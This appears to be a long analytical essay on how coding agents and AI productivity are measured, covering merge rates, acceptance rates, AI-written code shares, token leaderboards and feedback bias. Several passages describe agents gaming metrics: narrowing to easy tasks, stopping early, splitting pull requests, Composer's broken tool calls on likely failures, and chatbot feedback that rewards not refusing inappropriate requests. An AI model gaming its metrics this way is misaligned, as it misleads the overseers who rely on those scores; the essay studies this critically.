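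The merge rate is the number of merged pull requests divided by the number opened. A merge is an implicit signal, like an accepted edit, because a maintainer merges code to improve the program, not to rate the agent. The merge rate suits agents that work alone for an hour, when no user is there to accept or undo each edit. Maintainers also make far more of these decisions than they used to. More than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

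### Devin's published merge rate

Cognition, the company behind Windsurf, also sells Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks and returns pull requests. In November 2025, Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* reported that 67% of Devin's pull requests were merged, up from 34% a year earlier. Cognition attributes part of the rise to Devin's better understanding of large codebases. It does not give the number of pull requests, explain how it treats those still open, or break the rate down by kind of task.

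Cognition also uses merges to judge whether Devin's work had any value. Its *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes a system that estimates how many hours a person would have needed to do the work in each Devin session. If the session produced pull requests, its hours count only if someone merged at least one of them. This rule is more lenient for sessions with more pull requests. If each pull request had an independent 50% chance of being merged, a session with one would count half the time and a session with five would count 97% of the time.

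Third-party figures cover only public projects. Amplifying's *Devin* page, which tracks the agent's visible work on GitHub, gives a merge rate of 70.4% for 83,590 pull requests from late August to mid-October 2026, up from 60.3% in the preceding eight weeks. That is a large gain, but the users also changed. In the earlier sample, 1,756 people opened about 12,600 pull requests, while in the later one 1,220 people opened about the same number.

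### AIDev and the comparison with people

Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) published the first large study of agents' pull requests, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. Their dataset, AIDev, contained 456,535 pull requests that five agents had opened on GitHub by June 22, 2025. They compared 7,122 of these from popular projects with about 6,600 human pull requests from the same projects. The last column below leaves out pull requests that were still open.

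| | Merged | Closed without merging | Merged, as a share of closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 83% |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 62% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 71% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 54% |

People have the highest merge rate under either definition, but the order of the agents changes. Copilot ranks below Devin if an open pull request counts as a failure and above it otherwise. Merge rates also depend on the choice of projects. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a merge rate of 83.8% for 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, compared with 52.5% in AIDev, based on only 101 pull requests.

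Projects still merge a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's in at least one kind of work, making software faster. Davis (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, compared 1,130 agent and 1,130 human pull requests of this kind, collected through June 2026. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the people's.

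It is less clear whether agents make simpler changes. Li and colleagues examined one developer who submitted 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, almost as many as in the previous three years without one. The agent's changes altered the complexity of the code less often, but this is a single case. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that agents and people working on the same projects changed a similar number of files, but agents changed somewhat more lines.

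By 2026 the AIDev dataset had grown to 932,791 pull requests (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). Most follow-up studies use a curated subset of 33,596. Codex wrote 21,799 of those (*Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, 2026), so a merge rate pooled across agents is mostly a merge rate for Codex.

### A higher rate from easier work

Merge rates vary with the kind of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong et al., 2026) examined 7,156 closed pull requests from AIDev and found that projects merged 82.1% of those for documentation, 66.1% of those for new features and 55.4% of those for performance improvements. An agent can therefore raise its overall rate by doing more of the kinds of work that projects merge most often.

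Suppose projects merge 90% of an agent's documentation fixes and 40% of its features, and documentation grows from 30% to 70% of its work.

| Per 100 pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation fixes merged | 27 of 30 | 63 of 70 |
| Features merged | 28 of 70 | 12 of 30 |
| Merge rate | 55% | 75% |

The agent is no better at either task, and it now delivers fewer than half as many features. If s is the share of pull requests that are documentation, and d and f are the merge rates for documentation and features, the overall rate is sd + (1 − s)f. Raising s by 0.4 adds 0.4 × (d − f), or 20 points here. Even if the agent got worse at both tasks, with merge rates of 85% and 35%, its overall rate would still rise to 70%.

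In the published data, this effect is much smaller. Applying Pinna and colleagues' merge rates to the task mix Li and colleagues recorded gives an expected rate of 68 to 71% for people and for each of the five agents. The actual rates ranged from 38 to 77%, so the task mix explains little of the difference. If merge rates among Cognition's customers resemble the public ones, the task mix cannot explain the 33-point rise Cognition reported either. Even a switch from only performance work to only routine chores, which had the highest rate at 84.0%, would add just 29 points.

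For Devin, the public data point the other way. Pinna and colleagues found that its merge rate rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, while the share of its work devoted to features grew by 9.8 percentage points. Based on their merge rates for each type of task, that shift should have lowered Devin's overall rate by about half a percentage point.

These categories are broad, however. "Fix" covers both a misspelled error message and a crash that takes a week to trace. An agent that switched from fixing such crashes to fixing misspellings would look far more successful, even though its recorded mix of categories stayed the same. None of these studies measured difficulty within a category.

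### Who chooses the tasks

Users choose most of the tasks that coding agents work on. Watanabe and colleagues found that developers tended to use Claude Code for documentation, tests and restructuring existing code. Copilot works on issues that maintainers assign to it, which Li and colleagues think is probably why 42% of its pull requests were bug fixes. Devin can also explore a codebase and select tasks itself, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*.

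Vendors' advice influences which tasks customers give to agents. Cognition recommends Devin for tasks with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. Devin can also recommend which parts of a project to give to people and which to AI. This advice helps customers avoid failed attempts, but it also raises the merge rate as they learn to follow it. A company with a merge-rate target would therefore have a reason to make its recommendations too cautious.

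A natural experiment suggests that the merge rate can be a poor measure of a model's ability. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, leaving its users mostly with the older Opus 4.8. Merge rates barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written article about a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard. Developers may have given the weaker model easier tasks or corrected more of its work, or both models may have been able to do their usual tasks.

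### Does training make agents narrow the work?

No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by rewarding a coding agent for merges and then tracking which tasks it picks or how much of each one it completes. The closest cases, neither of which involved pull requests, are Composer's broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail and the acceptance predictor that sometimes scored fragments of code above full solutions.

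*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which projects merged larger changes less often. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) examined 7,581 Copilot pull requests and found that the agent tended to have taken fewer steps in its first run on those that were merged. Both patterns could simply mean that easy tasks need less code. Still, training on merges would reward an agent for stopping early whenever a maintainer accepted the partial result.

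Dividing the work differently can also change the score, even if the code stays the same. Cognition's *Introducing PR Stacks* explains that agents now often produce pull requests thousands of lines long, which people struggle to review, so Cognition proposes stacking several smaller ones. This probably helps reviewers, but it changes what the merge rate counts. If a maintainer would have rejected a large pull request because of one bad part, splitting it into five can get the other four parts merged and raise the rate from 0% to 80%.

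A company could test for narrowing by giving an old and a new version of its agent the same list of tasks. It would record which tasks each version chose and have someone compare the finished work with the original request, rather than with the agent's description of it.

### Merges without review

A merge is weak evidence of a pull request's quality if the decision to accept it involved little review. Russo found that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset were merged within six minutes. In projects that received work from both agents and people, 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's.

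The person who runs a coding agent often also merges its pull requests. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) estimates that the odds of a merge are higher when the same account opens and merges the pull request, by a factor of about 5,400 for agents' pull requests and about 220 for people's. The person running the agent may have checked its work carefully before opening the pull request, but then the attempts they rejected never became pull requests, so the merge rate leaves those attempts out.

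Missing reviews are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Amplifying found no review record on GitHub for 86.9% of Devin's merged pull requests. However, Baltes (2026) points out in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* that some proposed replacements for pull requests move review into conversations with the agent, which leave no comments on GitHub.

Projects also differ more in how readily they reject agents' pull requests than in how readily they reject people's, with Russo estimating that the variance between projects is 2.4 times as large for agents. A vendor's merge rate can therefore rise because it has gained customers who merge almost everything. It can also rise because reviewers everywhere have loosened their standards. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found that reviews had become faster, less detailed and more permissive,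 even in projects without agents.

Some faults surface only after the merge. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for people's work in the same projects. The agent that wrote the original code also wrote about 70% of the fixes to agents' work. Each fix is a new pull request, so an agent can raise its merge rate by fixing its own bugs. Suppose an agent opens 100 pull requests, projects merge 60, and ten of those contain bugs. If the agent then submits ten fixes and projects merge nine, its merge rate rises from 60% to 63%.

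### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

The usual alternative to scoring agents by merges is to run automatic tests on their code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives agents 500 real problems from open-source projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes hidden tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined whether maintainers would agree with the test results. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions, nearly all of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written the code.

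The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore expressed the agents' results as a share of that figure, so a raw merge rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke existing code or did not solve the problem.

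The agents had only one attempt, but a human contributor can usually revise a change after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The 68% figure is still useful to anyone who trains on merges because it shows how noisy a single maintainer's decision is.

### Fixed tasks and fixed weights

The simplest protection against a drift toward easy work is to give every agent the same tasks. Cognition did this in FrontierCode, a 150-task benchmark it built with open-source maintainers (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). The maintainers wrote down what they would require of each solution before merging it. A solution that misses any essential requirement scores zero, which removes the reward for doing only the easy part. A separate check penalizes changes to unrelated code.

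FrontierCode also reports results by difficulty. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. That works out to roughly 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. The same model's overall score could therefore range from 13% to 87%, depending on which tasks were included.

Fixed task sets have their own faults. OpenAI warns in *Separating signal from noise* that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, keeps the tasks in its FrontierCode benchmark private. This makes it harder to train on the tasks, but also harder for outsiders to check the benchmark. Fixed sets also can't keep up with what customers ask for.

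For live work, Pinna and colleagues recommend reporting merge rates separately for each type of task. A company that wants a single number can average these rates using fixed weights. In the documentation example, the ordinary merge rate rose from 55% to 70% even though the agent got worse at both types of task. With the original weights of 30% and 70%, the rate falls to 50%. Fixed weights can also account for difficulty, if someone other than the agent grades each task before the attempt. The count should also include assigned tasks that never led to a pull request.

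Cognition's estimate of hours is another partial remedy, because a merged spelling correction adds minutes to the total and a merged migration may add days. Its estimates correlated at 0.74 with those of Devin's users (on a logarithmic scale), and about half were within a factor of two of the users' estimates. Cognition acknowledges that the method misses defects that appear after the merge. Cognition could account for some of them by subtracting the time spent on later fixes, which Barnett's study shows how to trace.

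## Acceptance rate, share of AI-written code and token counts as company metrics

Merge rates by task type are useful to engineers, but executives and investors usually want one number for the whole company. Since 2022 the common choices have been the acceptance rate, the share of new code written by AI, and how much employees use AI. Companies can easily collect all three from telemetry, but none measures how much more a company produces. The few attempts to measure that directly have given much less favorable or much less certain results.

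### How the acceptance rate became a headline

In early 2022, GitHub looked for the usage statistic that best reflected Copilot's value to programmers. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey that GitHub emailed to 17,420 people who were trying Copilot in a free preview. Respondents rated 11 statements about four aspects of productivity, as well as the statement "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot". More than 2,000 people replied, and the researchers compared their answers with telemetry from the respondents' editors.

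Besides the acceptance rate, the researchers used the telemetry to compute the number of acceptances per active hour and the share of opportunities in which a suggestion was accepted and still unchanged after 30 seconds, 2 minutes, 5 minutes or 10 minutes. The acceptance rate predicted people's sense of their own productivity better than any measure of whether the accepted code survived. This gave software companies a reason to quote the acceptance rate, which was also the simplest measure available.

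The correlation between acceptance rate and how productive programmers felt was only about 0.24, though later papers have called the relationship strong. Acceptance rate therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in how productive they felt. If both quantities followed a bell curve, the programmer with the higher acceptance rate in a randomly chosen pair would feel more productive about 58% of the time.

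The study also compared different people at one point in time. Programmers who accept more suggestions may work in languages that Copilot handles well, and that may be why they feel productive. If a company raised its programmers' acceptance rate, for example by hiding half the suggestions, they might not feel any more productive.

Programmers can also feel more productive without producing more. Suppose felt productivity correlates at 0.5 with actual output, which would be respectable for a self-report. Given the survey's correlation of 0.24 between acceptance rate and felt productivity, the correlation between acceptance rate and output could be anywhere from −0.72 to 0.96. Ziegler and colleagues validated acceptance rate against perceived productivity, so its value as a measure of output depends on how well programmers can judge their own speed.

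### Feeling faster while working more slowly

METR tested that judgment in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed tasks from projects they knew well and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks.

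Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown itself is weak evidence about AI coding in general. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, the tools date from early 2025, and the developers knew their code so well that an assistant could add little. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) also cites controlled and field experiments in which AI tools made programmers faster. It reports that METR's researchers attributed the slowdown partly to reviewing and correcting the AI's suggestions.

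The error in perception matters more for company metrics. Reviewing a suggestion may feel easier than writing the code, even when it takes longer, so a programmer who accepts many suggestions may enjoy her day more. That has some value to her and her employer. But a company that uses her answers to measure output may report a gain when output fell.

### Why the newer trials give no clean answer

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI.

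Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that "AI can finish" in two hours but that would take him twenty. Another finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to turn down dull work.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other six, so the total falls from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. If she withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up from the experiment, leaving seven, the total falls from 70 hours to 62, a saving of only 11%.

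*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, looked for traces of this pattern in the tasks that developers did submit. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers can evidently tell to some extent where AI will help, so the withheld tasks probably had larger gains than the submitted ones. Reanalysis cannot recover the size of those gains because nobody timed the withheld tasks.

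Agents also made productivity harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and then found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Others chose different tasks because they had an agent, so even an accurate measure of time saved would not have shown how much more valuable their work had become.

METR therefore returned to surveys, with more careful questions. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced with it. The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the wording, between 1.4 and 2 times for value.

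METR expected this gap, because people use AI for tasks that have become quick to do but aren't important, such as building an interactive dashboard for a research project. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of her week on important work that would have taken 40 hours without AI, and 10 hours on dashboards that would have taken 80. She has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, so she is three times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth only as much as 16 hours of important work, she has produced 56 hours' worth of value, or 1.4 times as much as before. The increase in the amount of code she produced would be closer to threefold than to 1.4 times.

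Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misperceptions, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR found public work by only two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

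Companies' own surveys have often been weaker still. METR notes that Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 relied on surveys with fewer than 20 respondents, and the one for its Mythos model relied on a Slack poll of 130 people. METR recommends asking managers about the value their teams produce rather than individuals about their speed. Managers have biases too, especially if they chose the tools, but they can compare the finished work of several people.

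### Google's rising percentage

The best-known figure for AI-written code comes from Google. On the company's October 2024 earnings call, chief executive Sundar Pichai said AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. On April 22, 2026, he put the share at 75%, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. In each case, Google's engineers had approved the code.

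Six months later, Pichai dropped the measure. Fraga (2026) reports in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* that Pichai no longer considers the percentage of AI-written code relevant and that Google now tracks productivity and quality instead.

There is a simple arithmetical reason for a share to become less informative as it grows. Let H be the amount of code that people write by hand and s the share that AI writes. The total is then

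T = H/(1 − s).

A rise from 25% to 75% in the AI-written share of Google's new code could reflect more code in total or less written by hand. If engineers had kept writing the same amount by hand, the total would have tripled, leaving much more code to maintain. If the total had stayed the same, they would be writing a third as much by hand as before, leaving them time for other work. Near the top of the scale, even large increases in total code barely change the percentage. With the same amount of handwritten code, going from 75% to 90% would multiply the total by 2.5 but raise the AI-written share by only 15 points.

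The news site 404 Media reported in June 2026 that many Google engineers disputed the practical usefulness of the company's AI tools while management promoted them, according to the Chinese article *宣传与实操脱节，谷歌内部吐槽AI编程短板* (环球网, 2026). Such complaints do not show how common the problem is. But an engineer who approves an agent's code after an hour of corrections adds to the share of AI-written code just as one who approves it immediately does.

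### One day's work and five percentages

Companies seldom explain how they count AI-written code. In 2024, Google's researchers explained their method for code completion. They divided the characters that engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of accepted and manually typed characters, excluding pasted text. By that method, AI was completing about half of the characters in mid-2024, a few months before Pichai put the AI-written share of new code at more than a quarter. Both figures can be correct if they count different things.

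A hypothetical programmer types 1,800 characters by hand and accepts 1,200 characters of completions. Together they make up 100 lines, which she saves in four commits (recorded sets of changes), each containing some text from the completions. She also asks an agent to write tests. It produces 300 lines (9,000 characters), and she keeps 100 of those lines, which she saves in a fifth commit.

| What the company counts | Calculation | AI's share |
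|---|---|---|
| Commits that the agent wrote | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Characters typed or accepted in the editor, without the agent's | 1,200 of 3,000 | 40% |
| Committed lines that the agent wrote | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| All characters written that day | 10,200 of 12,000 | 85% |
| Commits containing any AI-written text | 5 of 5 | 100% |

All five figures describe the same day, and the 85% includes the 200 lines she threw away. A company could report rapid progress just by switching to a method further down the table each year. It might do so without meaning to mislead, because the first method makes little sense before agents exist and the second makes little sense once agents write most of the code.

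Requiring human approval rules out some of the worst code, but as with any approval measure, the share rises when hurried reviewers approve more. If managers set a target for the share, engineers can also meet it by letting an agent write long test files or by asking it to make changes they could type in a few seconds.

Figures from other companies are therefore hard to compare with Google's. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI wrote 20 to 30% of the code for some projects. He was speaking about the code in Microsoft's repositories, which would include code from before AI tools existed. If so, even 20% overall would mean a much higher share of recent code. But his figure was a rough estimate for only some projects, so it cannot support a precise comparison.

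Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a stronger claim in October 2025, saying that AI was writing 90% of the code within Anthropic. He also said that this did not reduce the need for software engineers, who could concentrate on the rest and on supervising the models. By his account, the 90% describes how engineers work more than how much they achieve. Anthropic, like Google, sells AI coding tools, so a high percentage also serves as an advertisement.

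Estimates for the whole industry vary just as much. In a survey by Sonar, a company that makes tools for checking code, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. In February 2026, METR put the share of GitHub commits written by Claude Code at about 4%. The two figures can't be used to check each other, because the survey asked people to estimate assistance from any tool, while METR's figure covers only commits by a single agent.

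### What happens after the code is written

More code is useful only if a company can review it, release it and keep it working. *Vibe Coding* cites telemetry on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, whose software tracks engineering teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

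A large percentage increase in a rare problem may be outweighed by a smaller percentage increase in output. If incidents rise from 1 to 2 per thousand pull requests, they have doubled, but a company might happily accept that for 20% more finished work. Faros's data are also observational, and the teams that adopted AI fastest may have been changing in other ways. Still, the share of AI-written code leaves out these problems, and anyone reporting the share could report them beside it.

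*AI-driven Software Development* rejects the amount of generated code as a measure of success and recommends measuring the time from request to release, defect density, maintainability, security and developer satisfaction instead. Teams can game these measures too. For example, a team can lower its defect density by adding lines of code while the number of bugs stays the same, which an agent makes very easy. But gaming one measure can worsen another. Padding makes the code harder to maintain, so a manager who tracks both defect density and maintainability is more likely to notice it.

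Stripe, a payments company, reports that its agents produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week that contain no code written by people. This count is closer to a measure of results than the amount of code is, and it is more informative than the percentage of code written by AI because it doesn't rise just because people write less. But like any merge count, it gives a corrected spelling the same weight as a new payment method.

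### Code and the speed of AI research

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes an assessment of the risks from automating AI research that can be compared with the 75%. Some accounts call the assessment an audit, but Google conducted it itself. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved.

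These findings are compatible with a high share of AI-written code. If writing code takes up a fraction f of a research project and AI makes that part k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/[(1 − f) + f/k].

Suppose coding takes a quarter of a research project's time and AI makes it four times as fast. The project then speeds up by a factor of 1.23. Even if coding took no time at all, the factor would be only 1.33, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results. If code review originally took another 10% of the time and now takes twice as long, the factor drops from 1.23 to about 1.10. A gain of that size is easy to miss among the other changes in a year.

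The result at Anthropic was different. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

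The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI progress is easiest to measure.

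Anthropic's safety policy now includes a threshold based on a similar quantity. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly caused the increase. Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

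Google and Anthropic both reported that AI wrote most of their new code, yet one found no significant acceleration and the other may have doubled its pace. The difference may be partly real and partly due to what each assessment counted as acceleration. Either way, nobody could have predicted the results from the shares of AI-written code. Anthropic's threshold is a better measure for this purpose because applying it means starting with the models' progress and then working out what caused it. It is also far harder to calculate. Outsiders with unusual access needed almost three months to produce a range as wide as 1.1 to 2.9.

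### Token leaderboards

Token counts measure output even less directly than the share of AI-written code does. AI companies charge for text by the token. In 2026, Meta and Amazon both had internal leaderboards that ranked employees by token use. Staff inflated their counts, and the leaderboards have since closed.

Ranking employees by token count fails because the count includes all the text a model reads and writes, whether or not anyone uses the result. An employee can climb the ranking, at her employer's expense, by asking an agent to summarize documents that nobody needs or by running three agents on a task that needs one. An acceptance rate at least depends on whether she accepts the output.

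The count would mislead even if nobody tried to inflate it. At each step of a task, an agent typically reads the whole session so far, so the total grows much faster than the number of steps. If each step adds m tokens to the session, the agent processes

m × n(n + 1)/2

tokens over n steps. With 2,000 tokens per step, a task of 20 steps uses 420,000 tokens. The table compares three ways in which the same task might go.

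| How the task goes | Tokens used |
|---|---|
| Two fresh sessions of 10 steps each | 220,000 |
| One session of 20 steps | 420,000 |
| The agent gets stuck and gives up after 40 steps | 1,640,000 |

By token count, the developer whose agent failed ranks first, with more than seven times as many tokens as the last-ranked developer, who divides her work sensibly and finishes the task. Some services store repeated text and charge less for it, which reduces the bill but not necessarily the token count.

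A token count therefore measures cost, and ranking people by it treats higher spending as an achievement. The count can still be useful for monitoring cost, since a sudden rise may mean that an agent is stuck in a loop or that a change has made a product wasteful.

The pressure to inflate a usage figure depends on what the figure is used for. A leaderboard that offers only bragging rights will attract some enthusiasts and a few jokers. Employees have much stronger reasons to take part, and nothing to gain from saving tokens, if they believe a low count could hurt their careers, whatever the official policy is.

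Some companies have openly linked AI use to employment. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in August 2025 that he had fired engineers who had not set up the company's AI coding tools by a deadline and had no good reason for it. Shopify, which makes software for online stores, calls reflexive use of AI "a baseline expectation" for all staff and requires teams to show why AI can't do a job before they ask for another employee. Neither policy ranks employees by tokens, but both give them a reason to make their use of AI visible.

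### When counting use makes sense

Companies have a good reason to count use when tools are new. Suppose learning to work with an agent takes an engineer 20 hours and then saves her one hour a week. Over two years, she would save about 100 hours, far more than the learning took. But she won't break even for 20 weeks, and if she has a deadline every month, she will reasonably keep putting it off. A company that sets a target for adoption, and allows time for learning, can get her to start.

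METR's first trial gives this argument some support. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor, the main tool in the trial, and people may well be slower with a tool they are still learning. In METR's 2026 survey, respondents with more experience of AI tools also reported larger gains. Experience may have made them more productive, or people who gained little may have stopped using the tools before they became experienced.

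The argument supports a limited target, such as the number of people who used an agent for real work this month. That target gives employees a reason to try the agent but no reason to use it more than they need, whereas a ranking by tokens rewards extra use without limit. The count is also more useful to whoever runs the program, because it shows which teams have not started. Those teams may lack access, training or a suitable task.

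Usage can also show a company where an agent is failing, provided that employees are free to stop using it. If a team tries an agent for two weeks and gives it up, the agent probably does not suit its work, and the people who chose it should find out why. Once the team has to meet a usage target, it will keep the agent running, and the company loses one of its clearest signs that the tool has failed.

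The case for pushing programmers to adopt AI is much weaker than it was. By early 2026, METR had trouble finding developers who would do half of their tasks without AI, even when it paid them $50 an hour and let them choose the projects.

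## When the users who leave signals are not typical

Implicit user signals can record every reaction accurately and still misrepresent users as a whole, because some people leave far more signals than others. Some use the product more often, and some react more readily each time they use it. Dissatisfied users may have left and no longer send any signals.

These differences multiply. The number of signals from any group is

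people who joined × share who stayed × sessions per person × signals per session.

Suppose the members of one group are three times as likely as other users to keep using an agent, use it three times as often, and are three times as likely to react each time. That group will leave 27 times as many signals per person who joined.

### Five percent of users, 76% of signals

The table shows an invented coding agent with 1,000 users, whose reactions reveal whether they like a proposed change.

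| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Signals per person | 60 | 1 | |
| Signals | 3,000 | 950 | 3,950 |
| Share in favor | 70% | 30% | |
| People in favor | 35 | 285 | 320 (32%) |
| Signals in favor | 2,100 | 285 | 2,385 (60%) |

Heavy users make up 5% of users but leave 76% of the signals. Of all the signals, 60% are in favor of the change, although only 32% of users prefer it. Even with a million users, the share of signals in favor would still be 60% if the proportions stayed the same.

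Counting signals can be reasonable when the change saves or wastes a few seconds per use, because the total time saved or lost depends on the number of uses, and heavy users account for most of them. But the company would be wrong to report from those counts that most users want the change. It may also lose light users who would have used the agent more if it had suited them better.

Public logs of coding sessions are similarly lopsided. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzes 20,574 sessions from two collections. One collection, drawn only from developers who opted in, supplies 28% of the sessions but 12% of the projects. *SWE-chat* (2026), the paper on that collection, found that the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker". In one of the collection's 20 topic groups, 61% of the prompts came from the company that makes the logging tool.

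### Heavy users in short A/B tests

Random assignment makes the two groups in an A/B test alike, but both contain only people who showed up during the test. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test reaches about 150 people, of whom two thirds are heavy users.

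Someone who visits on any given day with probability p appears in a test of k days with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A one-week test reaches 99% of the light users in the example, which nearly eliminates the problem. But a two-week test misses 62% of people who visit about once a month. The researchers show that where a product has many such users, the error is inversely proportional to the length of the test, so doubling the length only halves the error.

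That regularity allows a correction. If a test of k days gives the result h(k) = a + b/k, where a is the true effect and b/k the error, then

k × h(k) − (k − 1) × h(k − 1) = (ka + b) − [(k − 1)a + b] = a.

In a simulated 14-day test, the uncorrected result was about 7% too high, and the correction removed almost all of the error. When the effect also wore off as users got used to the change, the correction reduced the error from 11% to 4%.

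This correction accounts for who appears in a test, but not for how much each person counts. Meta's test of heart reactions also weighted people unequally, because Han and colleagues averaged over prompts, so someone who sent 200 prompts had 200 times the weight of someone who sent one.

### Who gives feedback to chatbots

People who use a chatbot equally often still differ in how much they react, and what they react to depends on what they came for. Hearts on Meta AI, for example, cluster in emotional conversations. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched the text of users' messages for feedback such as praise, corrections and rephrased requests. They used two public collections: WildChat, which gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, and LMSYS, which came from LM Arena, where visitors compare models.

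The researchers labeled 108 conversations by hand. In the WildChat sample, about half of the messages with feedback came in the user's fifth turn or later, so much of the data comes from people who keep talking. Praise was rare in both WildChat and LMSYS. In larger samples labeled by a model, the prompts that drew praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise the chatbot when it did not refuse an inappropriate request. The praised prompts were the best written on WildChat but the worst written on LMSYS, where many were attempts to get around the model's safety rules. A company that rewarded praise would therefore teach its model different things depending on where it collected the data.

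This feedback is hard to detect automatically. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find it, the model missed 64% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. If the model misses indirect complaints more often than blunt ones, it skews the data further toward blunt users.

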